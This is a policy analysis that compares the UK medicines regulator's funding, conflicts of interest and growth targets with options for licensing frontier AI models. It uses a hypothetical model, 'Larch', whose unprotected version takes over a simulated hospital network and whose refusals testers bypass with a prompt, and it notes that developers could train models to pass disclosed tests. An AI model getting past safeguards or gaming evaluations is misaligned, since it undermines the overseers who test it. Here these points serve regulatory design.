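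The last column fits the theory less well. Japan's regulator gets 85% of its budget from industry and routinely obtains data on individual patients, while Canada's gets about half and does not. Regulators without these data mostly rely on the company's own summaries, although they can ask for more. The MHRA's reliance on summaries is a weakness in its checks, but funding the agency from taxes instead of fees would not fix it.

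The MHRA has little direct financial reason to approve a particular medicine, because it charges the same assessment fee whether or not it approves the medicine, and the annual fee for one licence is tiny compared with the agency's running costs.

Critics worry more about dependence on the industry as a whole. Donald Light, a sociologist who studies drug regulation, described Australia's fee-funded regulator to Demasi as "a prime example of institutional corruption". The regulator denies any conflict of interest, pointing out that legislation sets its charges. In Britain, the equivalent concern is that the MHRA may come to see companies mainly as customers. In its *Business Plan 2025-2026* (2025), the agency promised "measurable culture change focused on customer service". That phrase is weak evidence of bias, because companies had good reason to want better service after the delays of 2021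 to 2024, and a regulator can answer letters promptly without being lenient.

Those delays are some evidence that industry funding and growth targets have not weakened the MHRA's independence. The agency was short of staff and could have kept to its timetable by checking applications less thoroughly, but it let decisions on established medicines run months late. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks also got worse, and the agency began giving lower-risk trials a lighter review while clearing the backlog.

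### What deadlines did to American drug reviews

The most direct research on industry funding comes from the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying the FDA to review their drugs, and the agency had to act on 90% of applications by set deadlines. Demasi reports that net fees rose from about $29m in 1993 to $884m in 2016.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked for an effect on the FDA's decisions. Approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and checked what happened once patients were taking them:

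| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A black-box warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems. Reviewers in a hurry may have missed something, or the drugs that are hard to assess, and so take reviewers all the time available, may also cause more problems whenever the FDA approves them. FDA staff disputed the data in letters to the journal. The researchers corrected errors and stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger analysis.

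Downing and colleagues (2017) examined review speed and deadline pressure separately in 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Medicines approved close to a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, which is hard to explain if fast review itself causes safety problems. Perhaps the FDA decides quickly when the evidence is clear.

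Research on the overall effect of the 1992 Act is mixed. Frank and colleagues (2014) found that about 27% of drugs approved after the Act later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 21% of those approved before it. The FDA also changed how it monitored drugs and used warnings over those decades, so the Act may not explain the difference. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. A regulator can therefore make more mistakes and still do more good overall, though the patients harmed may not be those who benefited.

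These studies are a limited guide to Britain. They mostly measure the effect of deadlines, which a regulator funded entirely by taxes can have too. American companies also have more say over the targets than British ones do. The FDA negotiates its goals with industry each time Congress renews the fees, which the sociologist Courtney Davis told Demasi was "the worst kind of arrangement". She prefers general taxation or a levy on drug companies. In Britain, ministers set the MHRA's fees after a public consultation, and the 210-day limit is in legislation.

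The MHRA's recent decision times do not suggest that it rushes decisions on new substances to meet its deadline. Even its slowest such decision between April and June 2026 came more than six weeks before the deadline. Decisions on established medicines come much closer to the limit, but most of those medicines are copies of drugs whose risks doctors already know.

The MHRA proposes refunds for missed deadlines from April 2027, which could make the American findings more relevant because a late decision would cost the agency money. Either an approval or a refusal would meet the deadline, but a refusal takes more work because the MHRA must first get the CHM's final advice. The agency could check for a problem by using dates it already holds to publish how close to its deadline it licensed each new substance and which of those medicines later needed serious safety action.

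### Staff and advisers with industry ties

An American study of 15 years of votes on FDA advisory committees comes close to showing that people with a financial interest in a company judge its products differently from colleagues who see the same evidence. Demasi reports that members whose only financial interest was in the company applying were more likely to vote for its product. Members with interests in several competing companies showed no such tendency, so the danger may lie in loyalty to one firm more than in contact with industry generally.

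Evidence about job moves is harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the FDA staff who approved cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. They may have been lenient in the hope of a job, or companies may have hired even strict reviewers for their knowledge of the rules. Ian Hudson, who ran the MHRA from 2013 to 2019, had held senior posts at the drug company SmithKline Beecham and later joined the board of Sensyne Health, a biotech company. These moves do not show how he made decisions at the MHRA.

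The MHRA has its own limits on shareholdings and on recruits from industry, and civil service rules can require people to get permission for a new job, sometimes for up to two years after they leave. The CHM's code of practice bars members from having current personal interests in drug companies, such as paid consultancies. Members of its specialist groups can have such interests if they declare them, but the chair can exclude them from a discussion.

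Demasi found that 32% of members of the UK's Covid-19 vaccine committee had declared financial interests, compared with none in Canada and 75% in Japan. She recorded the UK declarations as public. A year earlier, her BMJ colleague Thacker had examined the interests of British and American vaccine advisers but could not do the same for the MHRA.

A separate policy covers conflicts in the MHRA's own activities, such as doing paid work for an organisation whose product it may later judge. The policy dates from 2013, when the agency had recently taken over the NIBSC laboratory. An internal group decides whether each activity can go ahead and on what terms. The MHRA's *Corporate Conflicts of Interest Annual Compliance Report 2025/26* lists five cases:

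- **Vaccine samples.** MHRA scientists test samples from vaccine trials under an agreement with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder. A manufacturer might later use the results in a licence application. The group required that the scientists have no part in regulatory decisions.
- **Mental health products.** A government programme to develop new treatments has a person on secondment inside the MHRA until 2028. Other companies might suspect favouritism, so the group asked for a job description that rules out influence over decisions.
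- **The National Commission on healthcare AI.** Some of its experts have interests in the field. They must declare them, and the MHRA would remove them from discussions that directly concern those interests.
- **A partnership with Singapore's regulator.** The first company in the pilot has a senior partner who is also a non-executive director of the MHRA. The director stayed out of discussions about the project.
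- **A possible tuberculosis treatment.** The MHRA jointly owns the rights to this early research. The group let it proceed, with a review if the treatment comes closer to regulation.

The group let all five go ahead. That could mean that managers screen out bad proposals earlier, or that the group rarely refuses. The tuberculosis treatment is the most awkward case, because the MHRA could end up regulating something it partly owns. The discussion arose from a wider project to earn more money and rely less on public funding, so the project created a new conflict of interest.

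The MHRA reports that nobody has ever complained about how the policy operates, but this offers little reassurance because few outsiders would know enough to complain. The group's independent member also chairs the audit committee that endorses its annual report, which makes the outside check weaker than it looks. The policy covers particular projects and does not address whether the fees as a whole, or the government's growth targets, create a conflict.

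### From watchdog to enabler

In March 2022 June Raine, then chief executive, described the MHRA as moving from "the watchdog to the enabler". Critics quoted the phrase in a letter reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *UK Medicines Regulator MHRA’s Role As Pharma “Enabler” During Pandemic* (2024), and concluded that patient safety was no longer the agency's main concern. The phrase is too little evidence for that conclusion. The MHRA had just helped to make Covid-19 vaccines available quickly, and a regulator can enable good medicines by helping companies design better trials, without lowering its standards for approval.

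The government has since made growth a much more explicit part of the agency's job. When Lawrence Tallon became chief executive in April 2025 (MHRA, 2025), he listed it among his priorities, alongside patient safety. In its June business plan, the agency called itself "an engine for UK growth and innovation" and named patient safety and public trust as its highest priority. The following month ministers published a plan to make Britain the leading life sciences economy in Europe by 2030 and the third in the world by 2035. *UK sets plan to be Euro life sciences leader by 2030* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the plan included significant reforms to the MHRA. The agency also adopted a strategic aim called "10X innovation", meant to increase its contribution to the life sciences and the economy. *MHRA looks to become global leader* (Pathology in Practice) quotes the agency's chief safety officer,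 Alison Cave, saying that safety must continue to underpin the strategy.

These ambitions became agreed goals in July 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* (2026) came out of a wider policy of telling 16 important regulators how to support growth. The government also strengthened these regulators' existing duty to consider growth. The MHRA must decide 95% of national licence applications within 210 days. It is also to become the best place to develop and launch AI for healthcare, and will judge its success partly by how many AI devices reach the UK market. None of the goals measures harm that the agency has found or prevented, although it has separate targets for handling safety reports.

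On 14 October the MHRA launched its strategy to 2030. The MHRA (2026) defines its mission as "health and prosperity for all, through scientific excellence" and restates its purpose of protecting patients. Richard Torbett, who heads the drug companies' trade association, said the strategy matched and in many areas exceeded the industry's ambitions for the regulator.

The public record contains no clear example of the MHRA licensing a medicine on data it would previously have rejected, or dropping safety work to meet a growth goal. Either would be evidence that the growth agenda had weakened safety. Much of the agenda's effect may come through changes to the rules instead. The growth goals include recognising the EU's CE mark for medical devices indefinitely, subject to consultation. This would make more devices available in Britain and leave more of the checking to European certifiers. Ministers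 can make such a change openly without interfering in any assessment, so the MHRA's independence in individual decisions offers little protection against it.

### Whether faster decisions lower standards

The MHRA says in its business plan that it will bring products to patients quickly "without compromising our strict safety standards", helped by better computer systems and checks that match the risk. Queues don't protect patients, because no assessor is looking at an application while it waits. Removing them gives patients useful medicines sooner without shortening the assessment. Predictable decision dates also help companies plan, and the agency can meet them while still refusing bad applications.

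Critics answer that regulators often go faster by accepting less evidence. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, told Demasi that America's accelerated approvals can rest on a surrogate measure, such as a change in a blood test or scan, that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. An FDA advisory committee voted against approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but the agency approved it because it lowered a protein in the brain, and Kesselheim resigned from the committee. Britain's conditional licences carry a similar risk if companies are slow to supply the missing evidence.

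The agency's argument is strong where delays come from queues and old computers, but its critics also have a strong case about approvals based on incomplete trials. Average approval times do not show whether faster approvals come from fixing those delays or from accepting less evidence. Industry praise does not show this either, though the agency has started to use it as evidence of success. In April the MHRA (2026) listed more positive views among industry and other partners as one of its achievements for the year. Companies are good judges of whether a regulator answers on time, but they would probably also welcome less scrutiny.

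The MHRA could give better evidence by having outside experts reassess a sample of its decisions each year without knowing the MHRA's conclusions. Light proposes a separate safety board for drugs and vaccines, with its own staff and funding, modelled on the bodies that investigate air accidents. The board would examine harm after it happened, whereas the yearly reassessment might reveal falling standards before patients were harmed.

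### Why frontier developers would have more influence

Drug companies are very important to the British economy, but there are many of them, and the MHRA can refuse one drug while the company goes on selling others. There are few frontier AI developers, and each depends heavily on its latest models. If an AI agency refused to approve one of those models, it might keep the developer's main product out of Britain and lose a large source of its own funding.

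AISI also needs more practical help from the companies it tests than the MHRA does. A drug company sends the MHRA a dossier in a standard format, whereas AI testers may need a version of the model without its safeguards, a record of its reasoning and engineers who can explain a strange result. Legislators could require access, but they would find it hard to specify useful help. A developer that received a critical assessment might do only the legal minimum next time. Testers could start softening their language to avoid this, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

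AISI and the developers whose models it tests also recruit from the same small pool. AISI hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The institute needs people who have worked on frontier models, and nothing suggests that either has favoured a former employer. But a specialist in testing frontier models may have only a handful of comparable employers to move to, and will probably have assessed models from several of them, while a medicines assessor leaving the MHRA can choose among hundreds of companies, hospitals and universities.

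Governments have reasons to interfere in both industries. The MHRA is working with the FDA on medical devices as part of a wider pharmaceutical partnership between Britain and the United States. The British government's other interests are tied more closely to the AI companies it would regulate. In 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI agreement covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of AI in public services and technical cooperation with AISI. If a licensing decision went against OpenAI, ministers might worry about losing all three. They would also have to consider the reaction of the White House, which interrupted AISI's access to new models two months ago.

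### Safeguards for an AI agency

Publishing assessments is the MHRA practice that would transfer best to an AI agency. Outside specialists could check whether the agency treats similar models alike, and competitors would easily notice if it favoured one developer. The agency would have to leave more out of its published assessments than the MHRA does, so somebody independent, such as an AI safety commissioner, should be able to read the full versions.

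Outside expert advice would be weaker for an AI testing body than for the MHRA, at least at first. The CHM can find doctors and statisticians with no current interest in a drug company, but many frontier AI specialists work for a developer, used to work for one, or rely on one for research money or access to models. An AI committee could take evidence from these people but let only members without such interests vote. It might need to recruit from universities abroad and from fields such as cyber security and nuclear plant safety. The American findings on advisers suggest that it should be especially wary of anyone tied to a single developer.

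A ban on shares would transfer easily, provided it covered shares and options that recruits still held in a former employer. Keeping recruits away from their old company's models for two years is also feasible. In the earlier example of 15 assessments a year, a recruit from one of the largest developers would miss four. The agency would need at least two people with each important skill, so that it could still run a test when one of them was excluded.

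Restrictions on where staff can work after leaving would be harder to impose. A two-year ban on joining any frontier developer might stop good people from applying. A shorter paid break would be fairer. If ten technical staff left each year on the top advertised salary of £145,000, paying each of them for six months would cost £725,000, or about 1% of AISI's budget. They could not work for a developer during that time, and what they knew about its competitors' unreleased models would become less valuable.

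Funding that does not depend on an AI testing agency's decisions would help protect its independence, but less than it does for medicines. The agency could charge the same fee for a refusal as for an approval, as the MHRA does, and should not have to refund fees when it needs longer to investigate a serious danger. Developers should not be able to negotiate the agency's targets in return for their fees. But with only five developers paying, the agency would still worry about losing any of them, and a government guarantee to replace lost income would make it more dependent on ministers.

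The MHRA's rules help least with pressure from ministers. An AI Act could allow targets for punctual decisions but exempt licensing from the duty to promote growth, and could forbid the agency to measure its success by the number of models launched. It could also require the agency to publish, after each decision, what ministers, developers or foreign governments had told it about the application, and to send any secret material to the commissioner instead. Ministers could still press the agency privately, but the officials they contacted would have a legal duty to record it.

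## Whether the body that tests AI models should also license them

The MHRA both assesses medicines and decides whether to license them. For most higher-risk medical devices, it supervises the approved bodies that assess and certify them. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses many new medicines, and the European Commission grants the licence.

Parliament could organise AI licensing in any of these ways:

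- One agency: AISI tests models and licenses them.
- Separate regulator: AISI tests models and advises another body, which licenses them.
- Outside testers: accredited firms test and certify models, and AISI supervises the firms.

For any of the three to work, an Act would have to ban companies from releasing unlicensed frontier models in Britain.

### One model, three designs

Suppose an American developer has built Larch, a model that customers will use over the internet. The developer wants to launch it in Britain and the United States on 1 June, and applies for a British licence on 1 April. Testers receive the ordinary version and a version without safeguards. The version without safeguards takes over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts. The ordinary version refuses to try, but on the third day a tester finds a prompt that gets past the refusals. The developer replies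 that a new filter will solve the problem and that a real hospital would have better defences than the simulation.

| | One agency | Separate regulator | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who demands access? | AISI | The regulator, on AISI's behalf | The firm by contract, with AISI's legal powers behind it |
| Who tests Larch? | AISI | AISI | The firm |
| Who sees the full results? | AISI | AISI and the regulator | The firm and AISI |
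| Who decides? | A licensing official in AISI | The regulator | The firm, though AISI can overrule it |
| Where can the developer appeal? | A tribunal, against AISI | A tribunal, against the regulator | AISI first, then a tribunal |
| What follows the dangerous finding? | AISI refuses or restricts the licence | AISI reports it and the regulator refuses or restricts the licence | The firm alerts AISI and withholds the certificate |

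Under all three designs, if the developer refuses to hand over the unprotected version, its application is incomplete and it cannot lawfully launch Larch in Britain. The designs differ more when the developer cooperates but disputes the testers' findings.

### AISI as the licensing agency

The tester who got past Larch's refusals could explain the result, including how much effort it took, directly to the official deciding on the licence. The official might let a small group of customers use Larch from 1 June if the developer adds its filter, and the same testers could try to get past the filter that week. If testing takes six weeks and the decision takes another, the developer has its answer by 20 May.

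The campaign group ControlAI has set out a detailed version of this design. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI an independent regulator under DSIT, the department that ministers have since broken up. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for anyone building a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. Applicants would have to submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the system down.
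- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies that can carry out more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence, for companies building products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

A data centre at the compute threshold would have to run continuously for 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to train a model at the training threshold. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach the compute threshold of 10^17 operations a second at peak speed. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not realistically train a frontier model, probably including some universities. ControlAI wants the licence to be this broad so that developers cannot gather computing power secretly, but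 it would give AISI a large administrative job unlike anything it does now.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. Scientists would advise the board, much as the CHM advises on medicines. ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the ban would prohibit work that the leading developers routinely do. ControlAI may well intend this, since it bases its case on warnings of human extinction. But it does not explain how Britain would enforce a training licence against a company that trains its models in America.

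The main weakness of a single agency is that it would have to investigate its own licensing decisions. Suppose it licensed Larch, and in September a hospital suffered an attack like the one in the simulation. The people best placed to investigate would be those who had judged the filter good enough, and they would have a reason to blame something else. The eight-year delay over Primodos shows how slowly regulators can revisit an earlier decision. AISI could keep its licensing staff apart from its testers, but both would still report to the same chief executive.

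Licensing would also change AISI's work. A developer that challenged a refusal would ask to see the tests, and if it received them in full, it could train its next model to pass them, so the tribunal would have to hear some evidence in private. AISI's best testers would be preparing for hearings, leaving them less time for research and for testing the next model.

### A separate regulator advised by AISI

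In this design AISI would send the regulator a report on Larch covering the seven successful attacks, how the testers got past the refusals, the resources they used and the conditions they recommended. The regulator would hear the developer's reply and decide whether to license Larch. If it did so against AISI's advice, it should have to publish its reasons. After an attack in September, AISI could examine whether the regulator had ignored a warning, and the regulator could examine whether AISI's tests had missed something.

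A separate licensing decision takes extra time. If AISI tests for six weeks and the regulator needs another three to hear both sides, the decision comes on 3 June, two days after the planned launch. The regulator would also need specialists to judge the strength of the test results, and AISI and the developers already compete for the few people who can do this. Without them, the regulator would probably approve whatever AISI recommended, which would make it redundant.

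The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator. It recommends making AISI an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, that would improve the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessors. This proposal is compatible with a separate regulator, and with outside testers if somebody other than AISI supervises them.

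The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also seems closer to separation than to ControlAI's plan. It wants a power to halt models, and it wants the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that supports AISI's work. Those aims are easiest to combine if a body other than AISI holds the power to halt. But the committee does not name such a body in the summary of its November report, and its view that the government must ultimately decide which risks are acceptable is compatible with any of the three designs.

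A power to halt is also narrower than a power to license. If the regulator could only halt releases, Larch would launch on 1 June unless the regulator had intervened, so a slow regulator would leave the public exposed, whereas under licensing the developer would have to wait. The committee seems to want more than a power to halt, because it also lists the lack of safety evidence before release as a gap.

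Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has called for a broader oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This new body would oversee both Larch's developer and the companies that build recruitment or banking tools on Larch. AISI could advise it on the model itself, but much less on whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly.

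Some researchers propose that a new regulator for the most advanced AI enforce broad principles instead of detailed rules. The business committee also thinks regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology. For Larch, the Act might require only that the developer keep the risk of a serious cyber attack acceptably low. The regulator would issue guidance on which tests could show this, and could revise it as models improved, without waiting for Parliament. But the developer could not know before applying whether seven successes in ten attempts would be too many. It would also be easier for a minister or a foreign government to pressure a regulator with that much discretion.

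### Accredited testers under AISI's supervision

The developer would hire an accredited firm to test Larch, as a manufacturer hires an approved body to assess a pacemaker. If the firm found the same weakness, it would withhold the certificate and warn AISI. The developer might then try another firm, which might miss the wording that defeats the safeguards. To prevent this, AISI would have to know about every test that a developer began, including those it abandoned. It would be safer still for AISI to choose the firm, a rule that did not apply to the private certifiers of pelvic mesh.

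Some of what a system of accredited private testers would need already exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the British firms that have grown up around AISI. They point out that other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. If every accredited firm used it too, AISI could repeat a sample of their tests and compare the results. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal is much more modest than letting a private certificate decide whether Larch could launch. They want accreditation to help the government and private customers find competent testers, especially for critical infrastructure, and they accept that even this would take AISI beyond its present remit.

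The case for outside help is partly financial. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2tn a year with £80m for AISI, though AISI itself reported £66m in mid-2026. Private testers could charge developers directly and pay market salaries, so they could probably grow faster than a team of civil servants.

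But frontier models are too few to support much of a testing market. If five firms shared the 15 assessments a year in the earlier example, each would average three. A developer that submitted four models could keep a firm in business on its own, which would give the firm a reason to please it. Approved bodies can draw on many device manufacturers. The device system would suit the products that other companies build on frontier models much better, because there are thousands of them and each has a narrower use.

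The Prime Minister's suggestion that independent experts might work inside AI companies raises a similar problem. Experts based at Larch's developer could watch how the company used the model internally, months before anyone applied for a licence. But they would work every day beside the people they were checking, so someone other than the developer should employ them and decide when they leave.

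Outside testers may also lose control of what the public sees. In the hearing on 30 November, Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had good reasons, such as protecting its security, but readers cannot judge that from a redacted document. A law that relied on outside testers would have to ensure that AISI automatically received their unredacted evidence.

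AISI would probably have to run some tests itself even if private firms did the rest. Its assessments of cyber attacks and biological weapons may draw on secret intelligence, which a firm could see only with security clearance and secure premises.

### Why drug companies submit to the MHRA

Britain accounts for only about 3% of world spending on medicines, yet drug companies give the MHRA their confidential data and wait months for its decision, mainly because unlicensed sales are banned. A legitimate company has no practical way round the ban, because pharmacists would not normally stock an unlicensed product and the NHS, by far the largest customer, would not normally pay for it.

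Applying to the MHRA also costs a drug company little compared with what it has already spent. It has usually run its trials and written its dossier for the American and European regulators, so a British application adds a fee and some rounds of questions. The company does not normally need its own government's approval to send the MHRA the dossier. The MHRA still has limited leverage, because some companies apply in Europe first.

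A ban on releasing unlicensed AI models would be more effective at keeping them from organisations than from individuals. Banks, hospitals and government departments would not knowingly buy an unlawful service, but individuals could often reach a foreign version of Larch by hiding their location, much as people do to watch foreign television. A developer that stayed out of Britain would therefore mostly lose its business and public sector customers there, who may be the more valuable ones.

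Some invented figures show how the choice might look to the developer. Suppose Larch would earn £300m in Britain in a year, after which a newer model would replace it:

| The developer's choice | Cost in Britain |
|---|---|
| Pay the £2.2m assessment fee from the earlier example | £2.2m |
| Wait eight weeks after the planned launch | About £46m in lost sales |
| Wait five months | £125m in lost sales |
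| Stay out of Britain altogether | £300m in lost sales |

Waiting five months still costs less than leaving, but it uses up 42% of Larch's commercial life. A medicine with ten years of patent-protected sales would lose only about 4% from the same delay, so drug companies can tolerate a slow regulator. An AI developer might instead skip Larch's British launch and apply only for its successor. Britain would therefore have the most leverage if it could decide quickly.

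The developer would also consider risks that are not in the table. A stolen copy of the unprotected version of Larch would be more dangerous than a stolen drug dossier, because the thief could use it immediately. If the developer accepted a British licence, larger countries might be encouraged to require one too. The developer might therefore refuse the licence and accept a loss in Britain to discourage them, or comply early in the hope of influencing their rules.

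Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to Britain's in ten other countries. If several of those countries required the same tests and accepted each other's results, a developer could gain access to all their markets with one application and would lose much more by boycotting the system. The government is seeking common safeguards through a proposed Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants to be free to introduce protections before those negotiations finish.

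### Would a British law drive the models away?

Reynolds and Byrne are partly answering different questions. Byrne is right that Parliament can legally set terms for AI sold in Britain, but Reynolds objects that developers may decline them. Reynolds also told the BBC, Constantin reports, that having rules and nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that the answer is "not as easy" as passing a law.

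The day before, Metreweli had called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to their models, including open-weight ones. Her comparison with those industries supports testing before release, but it does not answer Reynolds's point, because both industries face similar demands in every large market and AI developers do not.

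The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cited against the government's October amendment. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain, or about 26 of the study's 375 language models. Euronews (2026) reports that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases across Britain and the EU. Some companies were much more cautious than others. Meta delayed or withheld 15% of its releases in Britain, and Anthropic delayed the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU by 71 days.

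These figures partly support Reynolds, because they show that developers do hold models back from places whose rules worry them. But *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the delays to data protection law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays in the period they studied. The problem also seems to have faded. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that companies had become better at compliance and that regulators had clarified the data protection rules.

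This evidence does not directly test licensing. Data protection law does not normally require a company to get an official's permission before it releases a model, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models were due to begin only in August 2026, after the study. A law that could block Larch would give its developer a stronger reason to stay away than any rule in GovAI's figures. The figures still suggest that a developer will stay if it can see what the rules require.

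GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. It reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and a restricted model, Mythos. As with AISI's early access in September, avoiding legislation would not protect Britain against an instruction from the US government.

Reynolds is right that losing the models would be serious. Narayan told Parliament in October that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. If Larch's developer left Britain, criminals abroad could still use Larch against British hospitals, but the hospitals' security staff could not lawfully use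 it to find the weaknesses first.

Some developers already give their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. GovAI lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples. A licensing law that applied only to public releases would miss these models, even though they may be the most dangerous, but one that treated them like any other release could keep them from the defenders who need them. One option is for AISI to issue a short permit for named organisations within days, while it continues testing the model for wider use.

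### Losing early access

Even if the finished products stayed available in Britain, AISI could still lose its early access to American systems, as officials fear. Byrne's answer works less well here, because the terms on which a company sells Larch in Britain do not control what it does before selling Larch elsewhere.

A licensing law would make testing more certain than it is under the voluntary system, but could easily delay it. At present, AISI might receive a new model, Larch, in April, weeks before anyone can buy it. Under a licensing law, the developer could launch Larch in America on 1 June and apply for a British licence in July. AISI would then have a legal right to test the model, but would receive it three months later than it does now, and criminals with access to the American version would already have had a month to practise with it.

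Parliament could encourage developers to give AISI early versions of a model during training by promising them a faster decision. The Act might set a deadline of three weeks after the final version is submitted for developers that had done so, and three months for everyone else. For Larch, the difference would be worth tens of millions of pounds in British sales. The deadline would apply even when a test went badly, so officials would need the right to pause it after a serious finding.

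### Whether separation would keep cooperation voluntary

Supporters of a separate regulator can plausibly argue that developers will speak more freely to scientists who have no power over them. An engineer might tell AISI about a worrying result if doing so would lead to a better experiment, but keep quiet if it could lead to a refused licence.

Separating testing from licensing works only if the regulator does not learn what AISI learns. Suppose Larch's developer voluntarily shares the model with AISI in March, and AISI discovers that the safeguards fail. If AISI must tell the regulator, the developer has given evidence against itself and may not share a model voluntarily again. If AISI must keep the finding confidential, the regulator could license Larch while another part of the state knows that it is dangerous. Parliament could hardly create a new system with the divided responsibility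 that the Cumberlege review criticised.

Health investigators have a partial solution. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body must normally keep what witnesses tell it confidential, so that hospital staff can be frank. It may disclose the material when necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. AISI could promise the same confidentiality for early research and minor faults, with the same exception.

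The exception would cover the findings that developers most want to keep from a regulator. Separating testing from licensing would therefore protect much routine scientific cooperation, such as work on better tests or advice on an unfinished safeguard, but would do little to reassure developers about a discovery that could stop a launch. A single agency could offer nearly the same protection by keeping its research team's records from its licensing staff, though developers might trust that arrangement less because one chief executive could end it.

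Separation would do even less to reduce pressure from Washington. AISI had no regulatory powers when the White House interrupted its access in September, so giving such powers to another British body would not have removed the objection. Separation might help a little in future, if American officials came to see AISI as a research partner and the regulator as the problem. But they would know that AISI passed findings of serious danger to the regulator, which could use them to keep an American company's product out of Britain.
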